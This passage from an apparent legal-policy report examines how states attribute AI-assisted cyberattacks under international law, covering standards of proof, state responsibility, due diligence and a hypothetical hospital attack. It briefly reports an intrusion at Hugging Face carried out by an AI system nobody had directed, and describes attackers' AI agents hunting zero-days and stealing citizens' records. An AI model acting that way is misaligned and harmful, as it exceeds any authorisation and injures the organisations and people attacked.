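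The company may also have incomplete information. Attackers reach models through private networks that hide their location, accounts they keep replacing, and resellers. Customers of one reseller, the gang with Ukrainian-speaking members, thought they were using Claude, but the gang was passing their requests to a different model, so Anthropic would have had no record of those requests. Even when the company can identify the operator, it may not know who paid. Anthropic saw signs that the French advertising agency behind the fake news sites had customers with an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that any government had directed the work.

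Some developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can use them. An attacker who runs one of these open-weight models on their own computer leaves no provider records. Exploit_agent combined leading commercial models with models its operators hosted themselves. If an attack used only local models, investigators would have to rely on the older kinds of evidence unless they found the attacker's machines.

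### How much proof a government needs

International law has no general rule on how sure a government must be before it holds another state responsible. The International Law Commission left questions of proof out of the Articles on State Responsibility. If a dispute reaches a court, the court decides. Chen and colleagues describe four standards, given here from the weakest to the strictest:

- Prima facie evidence establishes a fact unless the other side rebuts it.
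- A preponderance of evidence is more persuasive than the evidence against.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes the claim highly probable.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no room for a rational alternative.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has required something close to the strictest standard for accusations as grave as genocide. Courts do not translate these phrases into percentages, but the 77% in the invented example would probably be a preponderance and would certainly leave reasonable doubt, while 18% is well short of a preponderance.

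Few cyberattacks reach a court. The victim state investigates, decides for itself who was responsible and acts. Chen and colleagues report that, on the prevailing view, a harsher response requires stronger proof, but they disagree about what standard of proof binds a government that acts alone. The group's European members hold that international law sets no standard outside the courts, and that such a government bears the legal risk of being wrong. The Chinese members believe that it must meet some threshold, though they are not sure anyone can define it.

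Governments' own statements are not much more precise. Germany speaks of "a sufficient level of confidence" and the Czech Republic of "a sufficient degree of certainty". Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard. Estonia asks for what is reasonable instead of absolute certainty, and its statement collected by the CCDCOE suggests considering technical information, political context and established patterns of behaviour. Such patterns are of little help in identifying a first-time attacker.

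Some writers would shift the burden of proof to the state whose infrastructure an attack came from, because that state can get at the facts more easily. Chen and colleagues find that the law has not made this shift. The 2015 UN report also cautioned that an attack's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state.

CCDCOE describes the test for a state considering a response as whether a reasonable state would reach the same conclusion from evidence of the same reliability, quantity, directness and detail. But even a government that meets this test commits a wrongful act if it takes countermeasures against a state that was not responsible. At 77%, a government that suspended a treaty in response would run a 23% risk of committing such an act. A mistaken accusation without countermeasures or force is less dangerous. The Chinese members of Chen's team think it may not be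 unlawful in itself, though it would damage the accuser's credibility.

How investigators got their evidence may also matter. In *Scenario 05*, the victim state breaks into computers in the suspected state to find out more, and risks acting unlawfully if its suspicion is wrong. Chen and colleagues disagree about the consequences. The Chinese members argue that a state should not base a public accusation on evidence it obtained illegally. The Europeans would let it use the evidence but hold it separately responsible for the break-in. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 gives the Europeans some support, because the International Court condemned the way Britain had gathered evidence but still relied on it.

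Governments generally do not accept a legal duty to show their evidence. CCDCOE lists eleven that have denied having one, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany. But Russia has said that states should not publicly blame another state without supplying the technical evidence. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) proposed a rule of international law requiring anyone who publicly accuses a state to provide enough evidence for others to check the accusation. She criticised the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands for blocking such standards.

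Governments publish some evidence voluntarily. The October advisory on the hackers linked to the Chinese government included technical indicators that any organisation could download. These help network owners recognise the same intruders, but can't by themselves confirm who the intruders work for. The case for Eichensehr's rule is stronger now that an attacker's skill is weaker evidence of state involvement. When much of the proof is in one company's logs, outsiders can't check an accusation unless the company or the government releases some of them. Governments would object, with some reason, that publishing logs helps attackers learn what to avoid.

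### Who attacked the hospitals

For the first few days, the suspects include a state, a criminal gang, an activist, and an AI system that nobody had aimed at the hospitals. An intrusion at the software platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 turned out to have been carried out by an AI system that nobody had aimed at the company, and its victims did not know for five days who had attacked them.

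Investigators trace the break-in to the server in the compute state. Software on it had been sending requests to the AI company's model, so they ask the company, in the provider state, for its records, and it agrees to share them. Its logs contain the same commands as the hospitals' logs, at the same times, so the model's agents almost certainly carried out the attack. The account belongs to a customer who knows nothing about it. Then the company notices that, among the customer's ordinary requests, someone had used the key from an address in the origin state that the customer has never used. Suppose the student forgot, just once, to hide the connection. If the student had been more careful, or had run an open-weight model at home, the trail might well have ended at the rented server.

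The government now has good evidence about who ran the attack but knows much less about whether the origin state was involved. On the invented figures, the quality of the tools leaves the probability of state involvement at 18%. The internship with the military contractor raises it to 31%, or odds of 4 to 9, if such a background is twice as common among hackers who work for a state as among those who don't. The internship is unlikely to be stronger evidence than that, because firms of that kind hire plenty of computing students who never attack anyone. The investigators have found no server from an earlier state operation and no message from an officer, and nothing they have learned explains what the origin state would gain from four days of cancelled operations.

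UNIDIR recommends that a government indicate how confident it is in its technical findings. In this case the adviser should give ministers two levels of confidence, high that the student did it and low that the origin state was behind it. Ministers could safely name the student in public. On this evidence they could not take countermeasures against the origin state for carrying out the attack, because it probably didn't. The investigators should now look for payments, messages or instructions that passed between the student and the origin state before the attack, since they are unlikely to learn much more from another month of studying the code.

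## Deciding whether a private person's attack counts as a state's act

The investigators are looking for messages and instructions between the student and the origin state because, without them, the law will almost certainly treat the attack as the student's alone. In its commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility, the International Law Commission starts from the principle that states are not responsible for what private people do. To justify an exception, an adviser has to find what the Commission calls a "real link" between the person and the machinery of the state. The adviser can look in four main places, and the simplest is the state's payroll.

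### State organs and delegated authority

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. An organ is any person or body, such as a military hacking unit, that has that status under the state's own law, whatever its rank or function. Chatham House, a research institute in London, considers the hackers inside the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, to be organs of Russia. A victim does not have to show that anyone ordered an organ's attack. If a military officer, without permission, uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid, the attack is still the state's act under Article 7. An officer who hacks purely for private gain acts in a personal capacity, and the state is not responsible for that under Article 4.

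A government could escape Article 4 by keeping its hackers off the payroll. The International Court of Justice has partly closed this gap by treating a group as an organ in fact, though not in law, if it depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy, but few groups would qualify. Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) describes "complete dependence" as one of the invented terms that help states avoid international rules, and suggests it might mean that a group could not function without a state's support. On that reading, AI makes the category smaller, because an attacker who can rent or steal access to a model needs a government less.

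Article 5 covers people and companies outside the government that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. For example, a government might hire a security firm to run national cyber defence, or require internet providers to carry out surveillance. The state is responsible for what they do in that role, even if they exceed their powers. Lawyers have not settled what counts as governmental authority. Chen and colleagues accept that a statute, contract or executive order can grant it, but they say the grant must be explicit. A government that wants to be able to disown its hackers therefore has a strong reason to avoid explicit grants.

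Articles 9 and 10 add rules for private people who step in when the authorities have collapsed and for rebels who later become the government. Neither rule is likely to come up in the hospital case.

### Instructions, direction or control

Most disputes about private hackers concern Article 8, which makes a state responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Chen and colleagues treat instructions, direction and control as three separate ways to connect a person to a state, though lawyers often read them as a single test.

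Instructions are the most straightforward basis for attribution. An order or a request is enough, and it need not be detailed, but it must cover the operation in question. If the private person goes beyond the instructions, the excess is not the state's act, whereas a state is responsible for its own officers even when they exceed their instructions. This difference may matter more as AI agents do more of the work. If an intelligence service asks a private hacker to copy files from a health ministry, and the hacker's agents go on to shut down hospitals, the state can argue that it asked only for spying. Under the Commission's commentary, lawyers would then argue over whether the shutdown was an integral part of the operation the state had directed, or something incidental that escaped its control.

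Direction is the vaguest of the three. Chen and colleagues describe it as a continuing relationship in which the state leads and guides the private person without giving express orders.

Most of the case law concerns control. The leading decision is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The contras were rebels whom the United States financed, trained and armed to fight Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua asked the Court to treat everything the contras did, including their abuses of civilians, as American conduct. The Court refused, holding that American participation in financing, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was insufficient by itself, "even if preponderant or decisive". Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular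 operations in which the contras committed the abuses. The Court did hold the United States responsible for mines in Nicaraguan harbours, because the people who laid them were paid by the United States and acted on its instructions.

The Court applied the same test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had given those forces money and equipment and paid some of their officers' salaries. The Court found that the forces were not completely dependent on Serbia and that Serbia had not been proved to have instructed or controlled the killings. It required proof of instruction or control for each operation in which violations occurred, so general influence over the army was not enough. The Court held that Serbia was not responsible for committing genocide but had breached its duties to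 prevent the genocide and to punish the perpetrators.

Between these two judgments, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test. It was trying Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, for crimes against prisoners and civilians, and some of the charges required an international armed conflict. In 1999 its appeal judges held that a state is responsible for the acts of an organised armed group if it has overall control of the group. Overall control means supporting the group, for instance with money, training or equipment, and also helping to organise or plan its activities, but the state does not have to control each operation. For individuals and unorganised groups, the judges kept the stricter requirement of specific instructions.

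The International Court accepted in 2007 that overall control might be a suitable test for whether a conflict is international, but it declined to use the test for state responsibility. The tribunal tried individuals, so it had not needed to decide when states were responsible, and the Court saw no reason why the two questions should have the same test. Its main objection was that overall control would extend responsibility well beyond the principle that a state is responsible only for its own conduct.

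Most courts and writers now use the effective control test, and the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland have endorsed it for cyber operations. Chen and colleagues say that in practice this would mean the state controls the operation from start to finish and keeps the power to make it fail. Their example is a state that secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a popular program, supervises the work and makes sure that the program reaches its targets. Sheltering hackers, encouraging them, or giving them money or tools does not meet the test.

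### Adopting an attack afterwards

Under Article 11, an attack that a state had nothing to do with can still become its act if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. The classic example is the *Tehran Hostages* case, which the International Court decided in 1980. Militants had seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and held its staff. The Court found no proof that they had acted for Iran at first, although Iran had breached its own duty to protect the embassy. Two weeks into the occupation, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah. The Court held that by approving the occupation and deciding to prolong it, Iran had made it an act of the state and the militants its agents.

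Chen and colleagues say that to adopt a hacker's attack as its own, a state has to identify the conduct and accept responsibility for it, clearly and at the highest level. Welcoming the result or benefiting from it is not enough. Governments rarely accept responsibility in this way. In 2017 President Putin spoke of a "theoretical possibility" that patriotic hackers had interfered in US elections. Chatham House thinks such remarks would probably fall short, though an unequivocal endorsement of the hackers as part of a Russian state effort might have qualified.

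The Tehran case also depended on how long the occupation lasted. It went on for 444 days, which gave Iran's leaders the chance to prolong it. A three-hour break-in is over before most governments hear of it, and a state that is pleased with the result is then safest saying nothing. An attack that is still going on would be an exception. Chen and colleagues mention a suggestion that a state could adopt a private operation by using its own cyber capabilities to shield it from people trying to stop it.

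### When the support is a key, a server or a list

The Nicaragua judgment was about money, weapons and training camps. A government that wanted to use the student could instead offer access to a powerful model, time on rented servers, a few stolen passwords or a list of targets. In law, most of these are modern versions of what the United States gave the contras. Paying for a model or a server is financing or equipping, and supplying a list of targets is target selection. The Court held that none of these was enough to make the contras' acts attributable to the United States.

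A state can now get more from that support. To make the contras an effective force, the United States had to pay them, supply them and send people to train them, and Congress approved $24 million for them for 1984 alone. Such support draws a sponsor into operations and leaves officials, payments and orders for a court to examine. A sponsor of AI-assisted hackers can rely on the model for much of the training and planning. It might send one message containing an API key and never learn which organisations its money helped to attack. Because legal responsibility depends on the state's control over the attackers and not on the damage they do, a state can now support more damaging attacks while doing less that would make it responsible.

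Chatham House notes that the present rules date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks, which mostly only states could provide. Today's proxies can get cheap, capable hacking tools without any state. So with AI, a hacker whom a government has quietly equipped looks the same from outside as one who never needed a government's help. Article 8 normally attributes neither hacker's attack to a state.

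Some kinds of AI support could still satisfy Article 8's test of acting on a state's instructions. Suppose officers set up an agent, write its standing instructions and target list, and give it to a private person whose only task is to start it. The officers have then decided almost everything about the operation, and an adviser could argue that the person was acting on their instructions. It should not matter that software took the individual steps. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that neither Article 4 nor Article 8 depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act.

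A state's power to cut off support is weak evidence that it controlled an attack. Because a state can cancel an API key in seconds, while it cannot easily recall a rifle, it might seem able to make an operation fail. But in the Nicaragua case the Court looked for control that the United States had actually exercised, and a government that hands over a key and stops watching exercises none. The argument for control would be stronger if officers had followed the agents' logs as the attack progressed and decided at each stage to let it continue.

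A state may be responsible for supporting an attack even when the attack itself is not the state's act. The Court held that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua's affairs by training, arming and financing the contras. It also found that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by producing a manual on guerrilla warfare and distributing it to them, but it did not treat the contras' violations as acts of the United States. By the same reasoning, a state that gives hackers a model could be responsible for supplying it but not for everything they do with it. If the state's own officers stole passwords that it passed on to the hackers, that theft is also the state's act under Article 4.

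This route is useful but limited, because the victim still has to show that the support itself broke a rule. Arming rebels to coerce a government is a clearer breach than paying for access to someone's email.

### The operators in Changsha

The closest real case to the student's is GTG-10007, the group in Changsha that includes two computing undergraduates. According to Anthropic, it targeted about fifty organisations in fields from education to energy, including government agencies in several regions. It took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its agents looked for flaws in security products, and in one month, their work on network equipment alone produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. Another thirteen agents collected publicly available material on a schedule, some of it from US military and government websites. Software then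 scored the results, summarised them in the style of intelligence reports and sent them to a distribution portal.

Somebody was presumably meant to read those reports, and their subjects make a government agency the obvious guess.

The guess gives an adviser little basis for attributing the attack to China. Nobody has produced evidence that either student held a government post, so Article 4 does not apply. Even if the Chinese government had delegated authority to the security companies where one of them had interned and was seeking work, a former intern or job applicant would not exercise it, so Article 5 does not apply either. Under Article 8, there is no public evidence of an order or a request, and being interested in the same subjects as an intelligence agency does not show that the students acted on its instructions. No public statement has come close to the adoption that Article 11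 requires.

There are other explanations for what they did. A collection of working exploits would impress an employer that hires offensive hackers, and both exploits and reports can be sold. A buyer who pays for finished work may not have asked for it. If an agency did ask, the state's responsibility would depend on what it asked for. A request for summaries of American military doctrine might make the collecting an act of the state, but reading public websites probably breaches no obligation. The Southeast Asian government would need proof of an instruction covering the theft of its citizens' records, because the Court requires proof of instructions for the operation in which the violation took place.

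The public evidence is therefore consistent with a state operation run through students, a small business selling to a state, or two ambitious people building a portfolio. On that evidence, a careful adviser would not attribute the group's attacks to China. If the group was in fact a state operation, the law has failed in this case in the way critics of Article 8 predict.

### European and Chinese readings

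Chen and colleagues' December 2025 report from Geneva gives Chinese and European lawyers' shared account of Article 8. Their agreement is somewhat unexpected, because Western governments have long accused China of hacking through contractors. The report treats effective control as the existing law and overall control as a minority position. The lawyers also agree that governments could make overall control a special rule for cyberspace by acting on it and accepting it as law, but that it is too early to say they have.

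The Chinese and European teams disagree about the standard of proof, the use of illegally obtained evidence, and the burden of proof. The Chinese team thinks that whoever makes a claim should have to prove it, even when two governments argue outside court, so the victim state would normally carry the burden. The European team says that the burden of proof, in its technical sense, belongs in courts and similar bodies, but it still expects a government that accuses another to substantiate the claim.

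For cases like GTG-10007, this disagreement may matter more than any dispute over the control test. If there was an instruction, the evidence of it is probably on a phone or a government server in China. Requiring the victim to prove the instruction, under a test that only such evidence can meet, would protect any state that is careful about how it talks to its hackers. The European reading leaves the accuser freer to act, but at its own risk.

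### Proposals to lower the bar

Some lawyers favour an easier test. The most familiar is overall control, which the International Committee of the Red Cross supports. Chen and colleagues see its appeal, since states deliberately keep their dealings with hackers informal and below the level of effective control. But the tribunal designed overall control for organised armed groups, and many hacker collectives have little organisation. For individuals, the Tadić judges required specific instructions. The looser test would therefore make no difference to the student, and as more individuals become able to do what used to take a group, it may miss more and more of the cases that people want it to cover.

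Others would go further and accept "soft control", meaning influence through shared aims or ideology without any chain of command. This standard would cover patriotic hackers who know what their government would like without being told, but it would be very hard to apply because many people share their government's aims.

Chircop (2018) argued in *A Due Diligence Standard of Attribution in Cyberspace* that the technical and legal difficulty of attribution keeps the law of state responsibility from working properly in cyberspace, and that the *Tallinn Manual* had offered no convincing solution. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm to other states from its territory. A state that fails in this duty is usually responsible for its own neglect, not for the attack. Chircop largely accepted the Manual's account of what the duty involves, but proposed that a state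 failing in it should be responsible for the attack itself.

Under the usual view, the origin state might owe reparation for failing to act on a warning. Under Chircop's view, closing the hospitals could count as the state's own act, making it responsible for four days of cancelled operations. Victims would need to show only that the state had fallen short of a reasonable standard, without having to identify the officer who gave an order.

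The strongest argument against all these proposals, which the International Court gave in 2007, is that they would make states answer for people they do not direct. A rule like Chircop's would treat a government that did not want an attack, but was slow or short of investigators, the same as one that had ordered it. Attackers could also exploit the rule by working from a country they wanted others to blame. AI makes the objection more serious because every country will have more residents capable of a serious attack, and a state could be responsible for a growing number of operations it had never heard of.

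Chircop's supporters can reply that the present rule is also unjust, because it lets a state benefit from attacks while the victim bears the losses. That is fair, but it supports holding states responsible for what they did, such as supplying hackers, encouraging them or ignoring warnings, which the law can do without pretending that they carried out the attack. Chatham House similarly suggests that effort would be better spent on states that harbour or incite hackers than on rewriting Article 8. It expects that any change would take years, and that the states that benefit from the difficulty of attribution would oppose it.

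Chircop's proposal is also unlikely to win support from governments that deny having a duty of due diligence, because it would make the penalty for neglecting that duty much heavier. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* notes that Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada have described due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary norm. Even Italy, which considers the duty binding and admits that the Articles are difficult to apply in cyberspace, asks only for further dialogue on attribution.

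### The student, with one fact changed

The adviser's third question is fairly easy to answer on the facts so far. The attack was the student's own act. The student has never been part of the origin state's government, so Article 4 does not apply. The firm where the student interned works for the military and might exercise governmental authority in some of that work, but the student had left and was not acting for it. Nobody has found any sign that the state instructed, directed or controlled the student. The state has said nothing about the attack, so it has not adopted it.

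Investigators put the chance of state involvement at 31%, but the chance that the state is legally responsible is lower, because some forms of involvement, such as paying for the servers, would not make the attack the state's act.

Now suppose investigators also find a message sent two days before the attack. In it, an officer in the origin state's military intelligence service asks the student to take the hospital network down two days later. Everything else stays the same, including the stolen key, the rented servers and the three hours.

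The student's attack now counts as the origin state's act, because the officer is an organ of that state, the officer's request counts as an instruction, and the student carried it out. The officer need not have paid the student, supervised the agents or known which model they ran on. The adviser does not have to prove effective control either, because instructions are a separate way to satisfy Article 8. The origin state would be responsible for the closure of the hospitals if the adviser could also show that closing them breached one of the state's obligations.

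Small changes to the facts would reverse the answer again. If the officer had sent money and a list of hospitals but no request, the state would have financed the attacker and selected targets, which the Nicaragua judgment suggests is not enough to attribute the attack to the state. The answer would also change if the officer had been acting on a private grudge against one of the hospitals.

The adviser should also ask whether the message is genuine. A model can write a convincing note in the style of an intelligence officer, and anyone who wanted the two countries to quarrel would know what to put in it. Investigators would need to trace the message to the officer's account or device, or find a second source, such as an intercepted call, before ministers treated the attack as a state's act.

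## What the state an attack came from had to do

The student's attack was not the origin state's act, so the adviser turns to the fourth question, whether the origin state neglected a duty of its own. This claim is easier to make in one respect, because the adviser no longer has to find a message from an officer to the student. Police forces, prosecutors and ministries are state organs, so their failure to act is the state's own conduct. The difficulty is showing that the failure breached an obligation, most obviously the duty of due diligence.

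### A duty older than computers

*La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024) traces the duty to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality in war and the protection of foreigners. The best-known neutrality dispute began in 1862, during the American Civil War, when a private shipyard near Liverpool was finishing a warship for the Confederacy. American diplomats sent the British government evidence of this, but the ship sailed while officials were still considering it. As the *Alabama*, it destroyed dozens of American merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators held that Britain had failed to use due diligence, and awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and similar ships. They also refused to accept the weakness of British law as an excuse. The award is an imperfect precedent because the two governments had agreed in advance on the rules the arbitrators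 would apply, and Britain denied that those rules had been law in 1862.

Later cases made the duty more general. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) traces it through the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928 and the *Trail Smelter* case. The 1928 arbitration treated the duty as a consequence of a state's sovereignty over its territory. In *Trail Smelter*, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada had damaged farms across the border in the United States. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that seriously injures another state or people there.

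The most quoted statement of the duty comes from the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice said that every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly" the use of its territory in ways that violate other states' rights. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors had died. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

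The Court applied similar reasoning to Iran in the *Tehran Hostages* case. Iran's government knew the American embassy was in danger and had the means to protect it, but did not. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a mill on a river they share, the Court added that a state must both pass suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including against private companies.

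### Five conditions

The *Tallinn Manual* applies this case law to computers. Its Rule 6 contains the duty itself, and Rule 7 requires a state to take all feasible measures to end the harmful operation. Lawyers divide up the test in different ways, but for a claim to succeed, five conditions generally have to be met:

1. The operation affected a legal right of the victim state.
2. It caused serious enough harm.
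3. The state it came from knew about it, or should have known.
4. That state was able to do something about it.
5. It did not take the measures that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The right affected is usually sovereignty or freedom from intervention. Governments disagree about when a cyber operation infringes either. Britain does not accept that violating sovereignty is a separate wrong in cyberspace, so a British adviser would have to show that the attack was an intervention, which requires coercion.

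The harm has to be more than a nuisance. The Tallinn experts required serious adverse consequences, while the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities refer to "significant" harm. Neither standard sets a numerical threshold, but an attack that stopped surgery across a country for four days would meet almost any reading of them.

A state has actual knowledge if its own agencies have seen the operation or another government has told it, and constructive knowledge if a reasonably careful government in its position would have found out. In *Corfu Channel* the Court said that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but it allowed Britain to rely on inference because a victim can seldom collect evidence inside another country. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts advised the Court that nobody could have laid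 the mines without Albanian lookouts noticing.

It is less certain whether constructive knowledge is enough in cyberspace. The guidance that a UN expert group agreed in 2021 refers to a state that is "aware or has been notified in good faith", which hardly covers a state that only ought to have noticed. The Tallinn experts accepted constructive knowledge. Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, goes further in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), which ties the duty to the vigilance expected of good government and says that better technology raises the standard of what a state should know. On that view, a state with a large signals intelligence agency would find it harder to plead ignorance than a state with none.

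States' capacity to act varies even more. At the UN in July 2026, Kiribati said that the three people it had sent were together responsible for the country's cybersecurity policy, incident response, and legal and regulatory work. Nobody could reasonably expect them to trace an attacker as fast as the FBI. The 2021 guidance suggests that a state without the means to act should consider asking other governments or private companies for help. A state that turns down help has a much weaker excuse for not acting.

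The last condition concerns what the state did about the attack. Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a government that makes a proper effort has not breached it, even if it fails to stop the attack. The 2021 guidance says that states need not monitor everything that happens on networks in their territory, and the Tallinn experts found no duty to monitor or even to take general preventive measures.

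### Whether the duty binds in cyberspace

A government that meets all five conditions has fallen short of what other states expect. States disagree about whether it has also broken the law, because some consider due diligence a binding rule in cyberspace and others consider it a voluntary norm.

Norm 13(c), which a UN group set out in 2015, covers the use of a state's territory. Governments that doubt there is a binding rule take the norm's wording as evidence. Britain argued in 2021 that states have not yet turned something into a customary rule if they call it a non-binding norm. Israel has said that when states help each other stop attacks, they act voluntarily and not because they think the law obliges them.

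Two articles make the opposing cases in detail. Coco and Dias (2021), in *Cyber Due Diligence*, argue that computers need no special rule, because states already have a patchwork of protective duties that apply whatever the technology. These include the *Corfu Channel* duty, the duty to prevent serious harm across borders, and duties under human rights law and the law of war. Custom normally requires consistent behaviour by states that believe the law demands it, and Kenny (2024), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, found too little of this in cyberspace.

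Coco and Dias assume that a general rule covers computers unless something exempts them, while Kenny wants evidence that states have accepted the rule for computers. Every UN member has agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, which favours Coco and Dias on the basic *Corfu Channel* duty, since the Court did not limit that duty to mines or the sea. Their argument is weaker for more demanding duties of prevention, because states worked those out in detail for rivers and pollution but not for computer networks.

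The governments that have called the duty binding in cyberspace include Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. The European Union and the African Union have both included due diligence in common positions on the law. Those positions add many countries to the list, although African governments have said that each remains free to state its own view. Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand instead describe due diligence as a voluntary norm.

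Most of the leading AI companies are based in countries that do not accept a binding duty or have avoided the subject:

| State | Some AI developers based there | Position on due diligence in cyberspace |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Has not publicly accepted a binding duty; did not mention the subject at the UN in July 2026 |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Did not mention the subject at the UN in July 2026 |
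| Britain | Google DeepMind | Voluntary norm |
| Canada | Cohere | Voluntary norm, but joined a call to discuss it in July 2026 |
| France | Mistral | Binding duty |

These positions will matter more when the adviser considers the provider state, but they matter here too, because an origin state that has published a statement accepting the duty will find it hard to deny that duty later. The victim state also has to check its own record. If its foreign ministry has always called due diligence voluntary, it can hardly accuse another government of breaking the law by ignoring it.

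### What states said in July 2026

The UN's Global Mechanism discussed international law on the morning of 22 July. An automatic transcript of the meeting, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (United Nations, 2026), shows wide interest in due diligence but little progress on it. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, listed it with state responsibility as one of five areas the forum should work through. Estonia called it an obligation, and the EU included it among the principles and rules that apply. Costa Rica, Mauritius and Albania also raised it. South Africa was the most specific about timing, saying that a state must take reasonable steps once it has been told of harmful activity from its territory.

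Other states resisted. Cuba argued that no rules yet govern the diligence of states in cyberspace and wanted a treaty. Israel warned against assuming that rules made for physical domains carry over automatically. Britain spoke at length about how the law applies and China argued for a new legal instrument, but neither mentioned due diligence. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, the United States said existing law is sufficient, refused to support any language suggesting that states need new binding obligations, and urged states to carry out the eleven norms they had already agreed.

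Norm 13(c) is one of those eleven, so even a government that takes the American view can expect other states to act on a notice about an attacker in their territory. If they ignore the notice, though, that government can only accuse them of breaking a promise.

### The International Law Commission's new topic

In May 2025 the International Law Commission took up the topic of due diligence and appointed one of its members, Penelope Ridings, to lead the work. Her first report (A/CN.4/792) reviews material from the late nineteenth century to the present and sets out the questions to examine, according to the Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2026). Ridings introduced the report on 29 June, and members debated it at five meetings between 30 June and 6 July, according to the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). Governments could comment from 26 October, when the General Assembly's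 legal committee began discussing the Commission's work.

Much of the debate concerned whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right or a standard of conduct attached to some other obligation. Ridings observed in her lecture *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (2026) that scholars have moved away from the first view and now tend toward the second. If due diligence is an obligation, an adviser can claim that the origin state breached it. If it is only a standard, it measures how hard a state tried to meet some other duty, and the adviser has to identify that duty first. This was easy in the *Tehran Hostages* case, because treaties required Iran to protect diplomats. No treaty in general force requires a state to protect foreign hospitals from its residents' computers in peacetime. The adviser would have to rely on the *Corfu Channel* duty, and the argument would return to whether that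 duty covers cyberspace.

Oyarzábal suggested treating the duty to prevent serious harm, at least for the environment, as a version of the general rule against letting one's territory harm others, with due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state had complied. He warned the Commission against using environmental law as a template for everything else. The International Law Association, a body of scholars and practitioners, had to end its own study of due diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing fields.

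Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether due diligence belongs among the primary rules, which impose duties on states, or the secondary rules, which govern responsibility for breaking them. The Commission took several decades to write the Articles on State Responsibility, so a government dealing with an attack this year cannot wait for its conclusions on due diligence.

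### The climate opinion

International law already has a more demanding version of the duty for climate change. In July 2025 the International Court gave a unanimous but non-binding advisory opinion that described due diligence as a duty of conduct and said that climate change calls for heightened vigilance and prevention. States need laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that work, and a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate private emitters. Richer and more capable states have to do more. A state that disregards plausible indications of a risk breaches the duty.

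In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), the American law professor Eric Jensen argues that if governments applied this reasoning to computers, they would have to monitor networks and try to prevent harm. He thinks the effect would be especially large because private companies and individuals carry out most activity online. He contrasts this with the narrow duty the Tallinn experts described, which has a high threshold of harm and always requires knowledge. He sees no current cause for alarm, since the Court confined itself to the climate, but he expects some states to borrow its language.

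Jensen is probably right that the opinion does not change the law on cyber operations. Its reasoning depends on decades of climate science and a series of treaties, and a state can measure a power station's emissions but not its residents' intentions. Parts of the opinion would still suit AI-assisted attacks better than the Tallinn version does. Companies that sell models publish detailed accounts of how attackers use them. A government that has read those accounts and still has no law against breaking into foreign networks, or no officer who can receive a notice from abroad, seems to be disregarding plausible indications of a risk.

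### A wrongful act that no state committed

Read literally, norm 13(c) does not cover a lone attacker. It applies to "internationally wrongful acts", and under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, only conduct attributable to a state can be one. The student acted alone, so on this reading the origin state had nothing to prevent under the norm. The norm would cover foreign spies working from the origin state, but not a resident who did the same damage.

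The UN's own guidance points towards one of several ways to avoid this result. UNIDIR quotes the 2021 report as saying that a state should not permit "another State or non-State actor" to commit such acts from its territory. The governments that agreed on those words evidently thought that private people could commit such acts.

Another is to ask, as the Tallinn experts did, whether the operation would have been unlawful if the origin state had carried it out itself. If the origin state's army had closed the victim state's hospitals for four days, it would very probably have violated the victim state's sovereignty, and possibly the rule against intervention too. On this reading, the origin state's duty covers the student's attack.

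This problem does not arise in the case law. In *Corfu Channel* the Court referred to acts contrary to the rights of other states and never determined who committed them, and in *Trail Smelter* the polluter was a private company. Another of the eleven UN norms, 13(h), also helps. Under it, states should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate malicious activity from their territory aimed at another state's critical infrastructure, whether or not the activity is wrongful in the technical sense.

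The literal reading is hard to defend, because it would excuse a state for sheltering the people the victim most needs it to stop. But an adviser writing to the state the attack came from would be wise to cite norm 13(h) alongside 13(c), and to describe what happened to the hospitals before using any legal labels.

### Three hours and no warning

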